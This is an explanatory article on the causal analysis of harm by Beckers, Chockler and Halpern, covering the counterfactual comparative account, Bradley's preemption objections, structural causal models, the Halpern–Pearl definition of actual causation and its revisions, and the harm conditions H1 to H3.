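# Defining harm through actual causation and a default utility

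## The counterfactual test for harm and the causal models used to repair it

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a conference paper by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, uses mathematical models of cause and effect to define when an event harms someone. They expanded it in a journal article of the same title (2024). On their definition, an event harms a person when it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than both an alternative outcome and a default level of well-being, which depends on the context. The causal requirement and the default both respond to failures of an older, simpler test, on which an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

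### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers call the older test the counterfactual comparative account of harm: an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe it as the most widely accepted definition. The account concerns harm on balance, so if a surgeon's incision hurts and leaves a wound but the patient ends up healthier than they would have been without the operation, the operation did no harm. In the terms of de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2018), the incision is harmful "pro tanto" (as far as it goes), but the operation is not harmful overall. The account also doesn't specify what well-being is, so it can be used by people who equate well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain, or with the satisfaction of desires. Many philosophers count this neutrality as a strength,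 though de Villiers-Botha thinks it illusory, because views about well-being inevitably shape people's judgments about which events are harmful.

Beckers and colleagues put the account into a formula. Let the variable X stand for the event, with x its actual value and x′ some alternative value. Let O stand for the outcome, and let u(o) be the utility of the outcome o, a number that is higher the better o is for the person. Then X = x counterfactually harms the person if there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ such that

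- X = x and O = o is what actually happened;
- O = o′ is what would have happened if X had been x′; and
- u(o) < u(o′).

The phrase "there is an alternative" specifies which alternatives count, which the verbal version leaves vague. Under the formula, any better alternative is enough, however much it differs from what happened. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, instead compares what happened with the closest possible world in which the event does not occur, meaning the one most like the actual world in other respects. The versions agree when there are only two options.

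In a medical example from Richens and colleagues, the counterfactual comparison distinguishes two treatments with the same survival rate. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Doctors would still prefer Treatment 1, and the counterfactual account explains why. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, but half of the 20% whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so Treatment 2 harms one patient in ten.

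Researchers in automated decision-making still build on this test. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and counts an individual as harmed if the action that is better on average gives that individual a lower outcome than the other would have. The "harm rate" is the proportion of individuals harmed in this sense, and a cautious policy can try to keep it low.

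### Bradley's challenge

Treatment 2 kills one patient in five, and half of those would have died of the disease anyway. By the counterfactual test, the treatment did not harm that half, even though it killed them, because they would have been no better off without it.

This is an instance of preemption, in which one event causes an outcome and thereby stops a backup from causing it. In an example from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Ben Bradley that shaped much of the later debate, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, so the test counts the heart attack as harmless. Bradley's other main problem for the test is the difference between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he would otherwise have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he would have been, so the test implies that Batman harmed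 him. The test misses a harm in the first case and finds one too many in the second, so making it uniformly stricter or more lenient would fix one problem but worsen the other.

Bradley called both problems "very serious" but still considered the counterfactual account the best available. If even that account fails, it is probably because there is no single thing for a definition of harm to capture. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble", recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions, and advised moral theorists to stop appealing to it.

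Some philosophers found the case less troubling. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem argued that people speak of harm when something intervened to stop a better outcome that was already on its way, and of a mere failure to benefit when the better outcome would have required an intervention. Hanna was willing to accept that a person who goes back on an intended gift may do a small harm, and suggested that people resist saying so because they tend to reserve the word "harm" for acts they also think wrong. This is a fair point about small gifts, but it doesn't address preemption, where the intuition that the event was harmful is much harder to explain away.

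Another defence of the counterfactual test changes the comparison. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman describes an angry man who chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him had he not been applying what he learned in anger management. Choking is better than dismemberment, but Immerman compares it with the attacker's doing nothing, which makes it a harm. On the same comparison, cheering up a sad friend with a few kind words is not a harm when the alternative was to take the friend out for a meal. The repair is attractive for actions, but it is less clear how to extend it to a heart attack, where there is no option of doing nothing, and Immerman treats harmful events that are not actions separately. Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg, whom Immerman quotes, had already examined several other amendments. They concluded that the preemption problem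 kept recurring, and took this as a sign that the counterfactual account should be abandoned.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) have since found a problem in the medical applications as well. In *Counterfactual Harm*, they constructed an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. A doctor who compares treatments pairwise by counterfactual harm could therefore be left without a consistent ranking. Sawant and Stensrud would drop the counterfactual comparison and rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce such cycles. However, if survival is all that matters to the patients, this method again ranks Treatments 1 and 2 above as equal.

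Beckers and colleagues instead begin by observing that cases of preemption were familiar in the theory of causation long before they troubled the theory of harm. The philosopher David Lewis had used them to show that one event can cause another even if the second would have happened without the first. Philosophers responded by looking for a better definition of causation, rather than concluding that the notion was a jumble. A rival account of harm already relied on causation, holding that to harm people is to cause them to be in a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* presents this account and the counterfactual account as the two most prominent views. But Beckers and colleagues complain that the philosophers who defended such causal accounts never defined "cause" formally. Causal models provide a way to do so.

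### How a causal model works

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. Suppose that Nora is waiting for the last bus home on an evening when a storm may come in. Three variables describe the situation:

- *Storm* is 1 if there is a storm and 0 if there is not;
- *Cancelled* is 1 if the company cancels the bus and 0 if it runs;
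- *Hours* is the number of hours that Nora takes to get home.

The company cancels the bus whenever there is a storm, and only then. The ride takes an hour. A storm adds an hour to the journey by any means, and having to walk adds two. In equations:

*Cancelled* = *Storm*

*Hours* = 1 + *Storm* + 2 × *Cancelled*

*Storm* is a background (exogenous) variable, so it has no equation, because nothing in the model determines the weather. *Cancelled* and *Hours* are internal (endogenous) variables, and their equations are called structural equations. Unlike equations in algebra, these work in only one direction, with the variables on the right determining the one on the left. The storm leads the company to cancel the bus, but cancelling the bus does not cause a storm. Beckers and colleagues consider only models without loops, in which no variable affects itself through other variables.

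A context is an assignment of values to the background variables. In a model without loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables, and one can compute them by working forward from it. If *Storm* = 1, then *Cancelled* = 1 and *Hours* = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so Nora gets home after four hours. On a calm evening, with *Storm* = 0, the same equations give *Cancelled* = 0 and *Hours* = 1.

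So far the model gives only what actually happens in each context. To compute what would have happened, we perform an intervention, replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. For example, to find what would have happened if the bus had run on the stormy evening, we replace *Cancelled* = *Storm* with *Cancelled* = 0. The context is unchanged, so *Storm* is still 1, and *Hours* = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Beckers and colleagues write this result as [*Cancelled* ← 0](*Hours* = 2), which is true in the context *Storm* = 1.

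Crossing out an equation corresponds to a physical intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill on which the knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the level of the flame themselves, regardless of the knob's position. This changes how well done the meat will be but doesn't turn the knob, because the effects of an intervention travel only forward along the equations.

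This matters for harm because sentences about what would have happened are often ambiguous. One might reason that the company never cancels without a storm, so if it had not cancelled, there would have been no storm and Nora would have been home in an hour. Philosophers call this backtracking, and Hanna points out that it can be hard to exclude when using closest possible worlds. For example, if Batman had not decided against giving Robin the Batmobile, perhaps that would have been because the idea never crossed his mind. An intervention removes the ambiguity by keeping the storm fixed, so the relevant comparison for Nora is getting home in two hours.

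An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The but-for test, which lawyers also use, takes a single intervention. We set the event's variable to another value and recompute to see whether the outcome changes. Setting *Cancelled* to 0 changes *Hours* from 4 to 2, so the cancellation is a but-for cause of Nora's four-hour journey. The counterfactual comparative account in effect adds a comparison of utilities to this test, so if Nora prefers shorter journeys, the cancellation harmed her under that account.

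The counterfactual test also inherits the weakness of the but-for test. Suppose a landslide would have stopped the bus just outside the station, so that Nora would have had to walk anyway. Then she takes four hours whether or not the company cancels, and the cancellation is no longer a but-for cause of anything that matters to her. Halpern's definition of actual causation, which Beckers and colleagues adopt, handles such backups because it lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause.

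Someone has to choose the variables in the equations, and the answer can depend on the choice. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, lists some minimum requirements. The values of a variable must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that it always has exactly one value. Different variables must stand for logically independent things. A model of Nora's evening, for example, should not include both *Hours* and a separate variable for whether the journey took more than three hours, since one could then intervene to make it long and short at once. People can still disagree about whether a model that meets these requirements fits the story. Beckers and colleagues accept this, but they think people cannot have that argument until they have made the causal structure explicit.

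A deterministic model like Nora's is enough to decide whether harm occurred. Calculating how much harm to expect also requires a probability for each context. If storms come on one evening in four, Nora's expected journey time is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75 hours.

### Why a formal definition

Beckers and colleagues wanted a definition of harm because automated systems lack the informal understanding that usually keeps people from harming one another. One of their examples is a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Of two camps close together, one holds refugees and the other holds a rebel group about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone's sensors cannot tell which is which, and its software considers only the expected utility of the refugees. Bombing the rebel camp would save them, and bombing the refugee camp would kill people who were going to die anyway, so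 on that calculation bombing can only help. The drone bombs a camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. Most people would say that the drone harmed them, and a human operator might well have hesitated for that reason, but the drone's calculation includes no such reason to hesitate.

The argument dates from 2022 and suits the systems in its examples, such as drones and self-driving cars, better than today's language models, which have absorbed much of how people use the word "harm" from human writing. A second motive for defining harm does not depend on what a system understands. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for its AI Act, and noted that stakeholders had asked the Commission to define the term. Courts and regulators will have to decide whether particular systems harmed particular people, and the parties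 may disagree about this even when they agree on every fact. Suppose a hospital uses software to read brain scans. The software is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this death with what a human reader would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy available, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default.

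## How the Halpern–Pearl definition decides what caused an outcome

The software harmed the patient only if it caused the death, whatever default the family and the hospital agree on. To decide whether it did, Beckers and colleagues use a definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "Thirty years of smoking caused David's lung cancer" is a claim about actual causation, whereas "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim that can be true even if one smoker's cancer had some other cause.

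Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and Beckers and colleagues use this version.

### The three conditions

A candidate cause is an event X = x, or several such events together. The outcome, written φ, can be any statement about the values of the variables. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

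- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There are an alternative value x′ and a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 allows omissions to be causes, since failing to water a neighbour's plants is one value of a variable, just as watering them is. AC3 removes irrelevant parts from causes. Halpern points out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

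AC2 does most of the work. If W is empty, it is simply the but-for test, so every single event that passes that test is an actual cause. Holding some variables fixed lets other events qualify too, such as the cancellation of Nora's bus on the stormy evening when a landslide would have stopped it anyway. To include the landslide, the model needs a new variable, *Stopped*, which is 1 if the landslide stops the bus. That can happen only if the bus runs, so *Stopped* is 1 when there is a landslide and *Cancelled* = 0, and otherwise 0. Nora has to walk in either case:

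*Hours* = 1 + *Storm* + 2 × max(*Cancelled*, *Stopped*)

In fact *Cancelled* = 1, *Stopped* = 0 and *Hours* = 4. The cancellation fails the but-for test because setting *Cancelled* to 0 changes *Stopped* to 1, so *Hours* stays at 4. But AC2 allows us to hold *Stopped* at 0, because the landslide did not actually stop any bus. If we then set *Cancelled* to 0, *Hours* falls to 2, so the cancellation is an actual cause of the four-hour journey. This does not work for the landslide, because the journey time would depend on it only if the bus ran, and AC2 does not allow us to suppose that when *Cancelled* was actually 1.

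The variables held fixed, here *Stopped*, are called the witness. (Strictly, Halpern's term also covers their values and the alternative x′.) The situation the witness describes need not be one that could easily have happened. In Nora's case, a bus drives towards a landslide and somehow gets past it.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) concede that holding variables fixed in this way can look ad hoc, and they defend it with a loan example. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a lender's decision by two routes, through salary and through the lender's impression of the applicant's reliability. Someone might think it legitimate for the lender to consider salary but not this impression. To find the effect through salary alone, we change the applicant's gender while holding the impression at its actual value. Holding *Stopped* at 0 likewise isolates the route by which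 the cancellation itself made Nora walk.

### Rather than what?

Harm involves a comparison, so Beckers and colleagues restate the definition to cover when X = x *rather than* X = x′ caused O = o *rather than* O = o′. AC1 and AC3 work as before. AC2 now requires that changing X to x′ while holding the witness fixed produces o′, not just any outcome other than o. X = x is a cause of O = o under the ordinary definition exactly when some choice of x′ and o′ makes the longer statement true.

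Halpern's survey *Actual Causality* discusses a medical case from the philosopher Ned Hall that shows how much the contrast can matter. A patient has a serious but not fatal disease. A doctor treats him with a drug on Monday, and he is well by Tuesday morning. If the doctor had forgotten, another doctor would have treated him on Tuesday, and he would have been well by Wednesday morning. One dose of the drug is harmless, but two would kill him.

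Without Monday's treatment he would have woken up ill on Tuesday. The treatment therefore caused him to be well on both mornings rather than ill on the first. It did not cause him to be well rather than dead. If we remove it, Tuesday's doctor treats him and he recovers a day later. If we also hold fixed that Tuesday's doctor did nothing, he stays ill but does not die.

The same case shows that actual causation is not transitive, meaning that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat the patient, and that omission caused the patient to be alive on Wednesday, because a second dose would have been fatal. Yet Monday's treatment did not cause the patient to be alive. Lewis's theory made causation transitive, but Halpern's definition requires testing the first event directly against the final outcome.

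### The forest fire

The definition is more controversial when two events are each enough for an outcome. In a standard example, an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Let *L* be 1 if lightning strikes, *MD* be 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and *FF* be 1 if the forest burns down. If the fire needs both the lightning and the match, then *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*). If either is enough, then *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*). Both versions have the same context, in which the lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match.

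| Change to what happened | Fire, if it needs both? | Fire, if either suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the lightning | No | Yes |
| Remove the match | No | Yes |
| Remove both | No | No |

When the fire needs both the lightning and the match, removing either one prevents it, so each is a but-for cause. Removing both would also prevent the fire, but under AC3 the pair is not a further cause because each is already a cause by itself.

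When either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the lightning fails AC2. The forest burns without it, and holding the match at its actual value changes nothing because removing the lightning does not affect the match. The match fails for the same reason. Only removing both prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair *L* = 1 and *MD* = 1. The pair satisfies AC3 because neither event satisfies AC2 alone. Halpern calls each event part of a cause, rather than a cause.

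Halpern admits that people do not talk this way. One way to reconcile the verdict with ordinary speech is to say that what people call a cause is often only part of a cause in the technical sense. Another is to treat "there was lightning or a dropped match" as a single but-for cause, since there would have been no fire if that statement had been false. Halpern also sees an advantage in the verdict, because it distinguishes a fire that needed both events from one that needed only one.

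Adding variables to the model can change which events count as causes. Suppose the model also has one variable for a fire from lightning alone, another for a fire from the match alone, and a third for a fire from both. The fire actually came from both, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold those two at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire of any kind, so the lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match. Halpern defends this result by arguing that people who put such variables in a model evidently care how the fire started, and without the lightning it would have started differently.

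But if we add only the variable for a fire from the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this a feature too, because such a model distinguishes fires only by whether they were due to lightning. An arsonist could use this model to deny causing the fire. McDonald's requirement that variables be logically independent gives some protection, because it rules out a variable that merely means "match and no lightning". But it allows one that stands for a real physical difference, such as how fiercely the forest burned, so the two sides in a dispute could still defend different models.

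### The versions of 2001 and 2005

In both earlier versions, AC2 also lets us set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. When either event suffices for the fire, we can therefore suppose the arsonist never dropped the match. The forest then burns if and only if there is lightning, so the lightning is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, the match is also a cause by itself. These verdicts are closer to how people ordinarily talk about causes.

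But the extra freedom needs limits. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If we are allowed to suppose that Suzy did not throw, then the shattering depends on Billy's throw, which would count as a cause even though his rock never hit the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl blocked this with a second clause, a sufficiency condition. With the candidate cause at its actual value and W at its chosen values, the outcome must still occur, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we reset "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to its actual value, 0, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

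Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed that the 2001 condition was still too weak. In their example, a prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl loads and fires his own gun. Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob does not shoot, and Carl loads and fires his. The 2001 rules let us suppose that Bob shot and Carl did not, and the prisoner's death then depends on whether Ann loaded Bob's gun. The rules therefore count her loading it as a cause of the death, even though nobody fired that gun. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called the constraints "too liberal".

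The 2005 version therefore also requires that the outcome occur even if only some of the variables in W take their chosen values and the others are left alone. If we suppose that Carl did not shoot but leave Bob's action unchanged, the prisoner lives even though Ann loaded the gun, so Ann's act is no longer a cause.

### Why Halpern changed the rule

The 2005 version also faced counterexamples. In one, from the philosopher Brad Weslake, three switches can each be at −1, 0 or 1, and a lamp lights whenever at least two of them match. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The first switch's position doesn't seem to be a cause of this. But it is a cause under both earlier versions, because the lamp would depend on the first switch if the second were at 1.

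Livengood found a similar oddity in voting. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions, each of the 17 votes is a cause of the victory and the 2 losing votes are not. If we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, the losing votes also become causes, because we may then suppose that eight of the winner's supporters voted for the third candidate. The count is then 9 to 2 to 8, and if one of the 2 losing voters had also chosen the third candidate, the winner would only have tied.

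Halpern had dealt with many such cases by adding variables to the models or by ranking possibilities by how normal they are, but he was not fully satisfied with these repairs. He based a new rule on how people argue about Suzy and Billy. They point out that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not, rather than imagining that Billy stayed at home. Halpern therefore allowed W to take only its actual values. Under this rule, we cannot suppose that Bob fired, that the second switch was somewhere else, or that eight people voted differently, so none of the unwanted causes qualifies.

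The change also made the sufficiency condition unnecessary. When W and the candidate cause both have their actual values, everything is as it really was, so the outcome must occur. This made the definition shorter, and checking it takes less computation.

Halpern proved that every event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. The converse fails, as the lamp shows, so the modified definition is strictly more demanding. Whether it demands too much is harder to say. Suppose that one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much it takes to kill them:

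- If it takes 120 kilograms, each company's dumping is a but-for cause.
- If it takes 50, either amount would have been enough, and only the two together are a cause.
- If it takes 80, only the larger company's dumping is a cause, because its 100 kilograms would have killed the fish whatever the other company did.

In the 80-kilogram case, Halpern notes, the law would typically treat the smaller company as a contributing cause. The earlier definitions do so only if the larger company could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, so that the smaller company's 60 would have made the difference. It seems strange for the smaller company's status to depend on that. Halpern suggests leaving such cases to separate measures of responsibility and blame. He also knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the most one can do is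 show that a definition is useful.

### What rival definitions contest

Beckers and colleagues chose the modified definition "for definiteness" and say that most of their account would work with other definitions. Researchers still use the modified definition for other purposes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on it, while earlier probabilistic extensions used the original version. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) adapts all three versions to fault trees. But rival definitions give different answers in at least two kinds of case, and both could affect verdicts about harm.

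In the forest fire example, lightning and a match are each enough to start the fire. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther's latest definition makes each a cause by itself, which *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) describes as the intuitive verdict. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer 2021) rejects treating the two events as a joint cause and argues that actual causation is more than one concept. An event is a "total" cause if it passes the but-for test, a "path-changing" cause if it passes with other variables held at their actual values, and a "contributing" cause if it passes only with some of them at other values. Fischer connects these concepts to prevention. Removing a total cause is enough to prevent the outcome. With a path-changing cause such as Suzy's throw, one must also stop the backup, and with contributing causes such as the lightning and the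 match, one must deal with each separately. The division is sensible for someone trying to prevent fires, but a definition of harm has to specify which of the three concepts it relies on.

The other disputed case is a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. Most people would say that the switch's position is not a cause of the lamp lighting, because it lights either way. The modified definition counts the position as a cause, because if we hold the unused circuit at its actual value, off, and move the switch, the lamp goes out. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) take this as evidence that the definition does not test whether an event helped to produce the outcome or merely changed how it came about.

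Lee and Bareinboim's own definition allows a variable to serve as a witness only if changing the candidate cause would not affect it, but the variable may then take any value. Moving the switch would turn on the unused circuit, so we cannot hold that circuit off, and the switch is not a cause. Removing the lightning would not affect the match, so we may suppose there was no match, and the lightning becomes a cause by itself. The definition also requires every step between cause and outcome to be a cause in its own right. The drawback of these changes is that in a model that leaves out the intermediate steps, an event that preempts a backup is no longer a cause. They accept this and conclude that telling preemption from switching depends on the model rather than the definition.

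Halpern had made a similar point with a railway switch. In a model with one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive. If the model instead has a separate variable for each track, recording whether the train took it, flipping the switch did cause the arrival, unless one also appeals to a normality ranking.

Lee and Bareinboim support their definition with a table of canonical examples that it classifies correctly and its rivals do not. Beckers questions this method because people disagree about the right verdict in many of the usual examples, and even when they agree about the story, they disagree about which model represents it. Andreas and Günther, who have published seven definitions, changed their minds about what separates a switch from a case of preemption. The modified definition therefore gains some support from a derivation that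 does not start from examples. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers began with the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. He made this idea precise in different ways and arrived at twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. The support is limited because the other eleven have the same starting point.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, doubt that causal models of this kind contain enough information to determine what caused an outcome. The existing definitions all assume that the background variables keep their values in the imagined situation, and that the same equations govern both what we observe and what would follow from an intervention. Park and colleagues describe students whose attendance at a revision class affects their exam results. If their teachers promised them a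 pass regardless, none of them would attend, so fixing the result also affects attendance. No standard model can represent this loop. In their view, inferring what caused an outcome from observing it is an ill-posed problem without further assumptions, which they do not supply. Beckers and colleagues start from a given model, so for them the difficulty is finding one that fits.

Halpern and Pass drop the requirement of a causal model. On their definition, A caused B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false, again subject to a minimality condition. In causal models this agrees with the modified definition, but it also applies to any other theory of what would have happened, including theories that allow backtracking. A no longer has to be a list of events, so "there was lightning or a dropped match" can itself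 be a candidate cause.

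## The definition of harm, condition by condition

An actual cause can be good for people as easily as bad for them, so a definition of harm also needs a measure of how good each outcome is. Beckers and colleagues use what they call a causal utility model. This is a causal model that also has:

- an outcome variable, O, whose value covers everything about the result that matters to the person;
- a utility function, u, which gives each value of O a number from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best); and
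- a default utility, d, also between 0 and 1.

In symbols, the model is M = ((U, V, R), F, u, d), where U and V are the background and internal variables, R lists their possible values, and F contains the equations. O is one of the internal variables.

The utilities normally reflect the person's own preferences, but they don't have to. For example, we might use a parent's utilities to decide whether the parent harms a child by refusing to buy ice cream. The default depends on the context, so strictly d should be a function that gives each context a number, though a single number is enough for the paper's examples. The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022), a companion paper on how much harm an event does, allows u and d to be any real numbers. This doesn't change which events are harmful, because the conditions for harm depend only on which of two numbers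 is larger.

For Nora, O is *Hours*. If each extra hour is equally bad for her, journeys of one, two, three and four hours have utilities of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. If the default is an ordinary one-hour ride home, d is 1.

### One variable for everything that matters

Most events affect a person in several ways. Beckers and colleagues combine these effects in a single variable, O, instead of giving each its own variable. They do not want to consider how one part of an outcome affects another, so they allow interventions only on complete outcomes.

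Suppose an operation cures a patient but leaves a scar. Without it, the patient would have stayed ill and had no scar. If health and the scar have separate variables, AC2 lets us hold health at its actual value, "cured", while we remove the operation. The patient is then cured and has no scar, which is better than what actually happened. If the default is good health without a scar, the definition then wrongly counts the operation as harmful, along with every other successful operation that leaves a mark. If O covers both health and the scar, removing the operation gives "ill, no scar", which is worse than "cured, with a scar", so the operation did no harm.

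Beckers and colleagues seem to break their own rule in one example. Someone must choose which of two children will live, knowing that the other will die. The chooser would prefer that both live and finds the two possible results equally bad. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed that the first child lives, switch the choice to the second, and reach an outcome in which both live. They conclude that choosing the first child harmed the chooser. But each child's survival is part of the outcome, just as the cure was part of the operation's outcome. If O covers both children, switching the choice only replaces one outcome with another of equal utility, so the chooser is not harmed. One could reply that the children's survival causes the outcome rather than being part of it, but then the same could be said of the patient's health.

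The modeller also has to decide what period O covers. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, discusses an example that Matthew Hanser took from the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*. An accident shatters the hero's legs, and surgeons give him bionic ones that let him run faster than ever. Northcott thinks the accident harmed him if we consider only his well-being immediately afterwards, but benefited him if we also count his life after the operation. A causal utility model has only one O, so assessing both periods takes two models.

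### H1, H2 and H3

Suppose that X = x and O = o actually happened. Then X = x harms the person if there is an alternative value x′ for which two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: There is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

X = x *strictly* harms the person if the same x′ also satisfies a further condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed if X had been x′.

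We find o″ by changing X to x′ and letting everything else follow from the equations. We find o′ the same way, except that we may also hold a witness fixed. For example, when a landslide would have stopped Nora's bus, o″ is the four-hour journey and o′ is the two-hour one.

H3 makes a difference only if o″ is worse than what actually happened and o′ is better. This requires at least three possible outcomes and a case in which actual causation and but-for causation differ. Beckers and colleagues think H3 matters so rarely that they leave it out of most of the companion paper.

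H2 does not require the better outcome to reach the default. On the stormy evening without a landslide, Nora would have taken two hours to get home if the bus had run. That journey has a utility of ⅔, which is below the default of 1. The cancellation still harmed her, because it made the journey take four hours instead. Beckers and colleagues say that an event "causes the person's utility to be lower than the default" only when the utility of o′ is at or above the default.

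Any single event that passes the counterfactual test also passes H2, because the witness can be empty. H2 is therefore more lenient than that test and can count Batman's heart attack as a harm. H1 adds a requirement that can exclude his decision to keep the golf clubs. Together, the two conditions can address both of Bradley's problems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) recommends H1 and H2 as a starting point for formal safety specifications, which developers could check against a model of the world. Its informal summary requires an alternative event that "would have led to" a better outcome. Taken literally, this wording would bring back the preemption problem, since Batman would have died even without the heart attack. The more formal version after it avoids the problem by requiring that the event rather than the alternative *caused* the worse outcome.

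### Checking for harm step by step

Given a model and a context, we can check whether a single event X = x harmed someone as follows:

1. Compute the actual outcome o. If u(o) is at least d, stop, because H1 fails and there was no harm.
2. List the alternative values of X.
3. List the possible witnesses. These are all the sets of internal variables other than X and O, including the empty set.
4. For each combination of an alternative and a witness, set X to the alternative, hold the witness at its actual values, and compute the outcome.
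5. If any of these outcomes has a higher utility than o, the event harmed the person.
6. To check for strict harm, take each alternative that succeeded in step 5 and compute its outcome with nothing held fixed. If at least one of these outcomes is no worse than o, the harm was strict.

Using O as a witness would not help, because the outcome cannot change if O is held fixed. AC3 needs no separate check, because a single event has no smaller part that could be the cause instead.

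When Nora's bus is cancelled and there is also a landslide, her journey takes four hours and has a utility of 0, so H1 holds. The only alternative is *Cancelled* = 0, and the only possible witnesses are the empty set and *Stopped*. With *Stopped* held at 0, running the bus shortens her journey, so the cancellation harmed her. The harm was strict because running the bus would not have made her journey longer.

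One successful combination is enough. The number of possible witnesses doubles with each added internal variable, so checking by hand is practical only for small models.

### Northcott and Bontly

Causal accounts of harm typically require that an event cause some state of affairs and that this state be a harm for the person. They differ on what makes the state a harm. On one version, it must be bad in itself. On another, the person must have been better off without it. Zhou observes in *What it means for an event to harm* that causal accounts have recently received more attention.

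Northcott added contrasts to both the cause and the effect. On his definition, a person suffers harm when one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another, and the actual outcome leaves the person worse off than the alternative would have. He uses the death of Socrates to show why the cause needs a contrast. Sipping hemlock harmed Socrates if the alternative was sipping wine, but not if the alternative was guzzling the hemlock.

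For Northcott, the context determines the contrasts, and there is no fact about whether an event harmed someone until we specify those contrasts. Beckers and colleagues ask only whether at least one alternative in the model satisfies the conditions. If the model includes the option of drinking wine, then sipping the hemlock harmed Socrates, even if the model also includes the option of guzzling it. Context still affects the answer, but through the default and the choice of variables and their values.

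This gives up Northcott's way of explaining why only some omissions count as harm. If a friend who is looking after someone's plants fails to water them and they die, the friend has harmed the owner. The Queen of England did not water them either, but nobody would say that she harmed the owner. Northcott explains the difference by saying that we take seriously the alternative in which the friend waters the plants, but not the one in which the Queen does. A definition that accepts any alternative in the model needs some other way to exclude the Queen.

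Northcott also uses a simpler notion of causation. His causal condition amounts to requiring that the alternative event would have led to the alternative effect, so preemption remains a difficulty. He doubts that preemption refutes his account, because people's judgments about it vary even when the cases have the same structure. In an example from Hanser, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs would have done so, and people agree that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper. In another example, a departing hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons and would otherwise have given him one of those. People typically deny that returning the coupon harmed the new guest.

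Halpern's definition can account for the loan shark, but it can also give the unwanted verdict about the coupon. Suppose the model has one variable for whether the new guest gets the returned coupon and another for whether he gets a spare one. We can then hold fixed that he did not get a spare, in which case he stays well without the returned coupon. If the default is good health, then by this definition returning the coupon harmed him.

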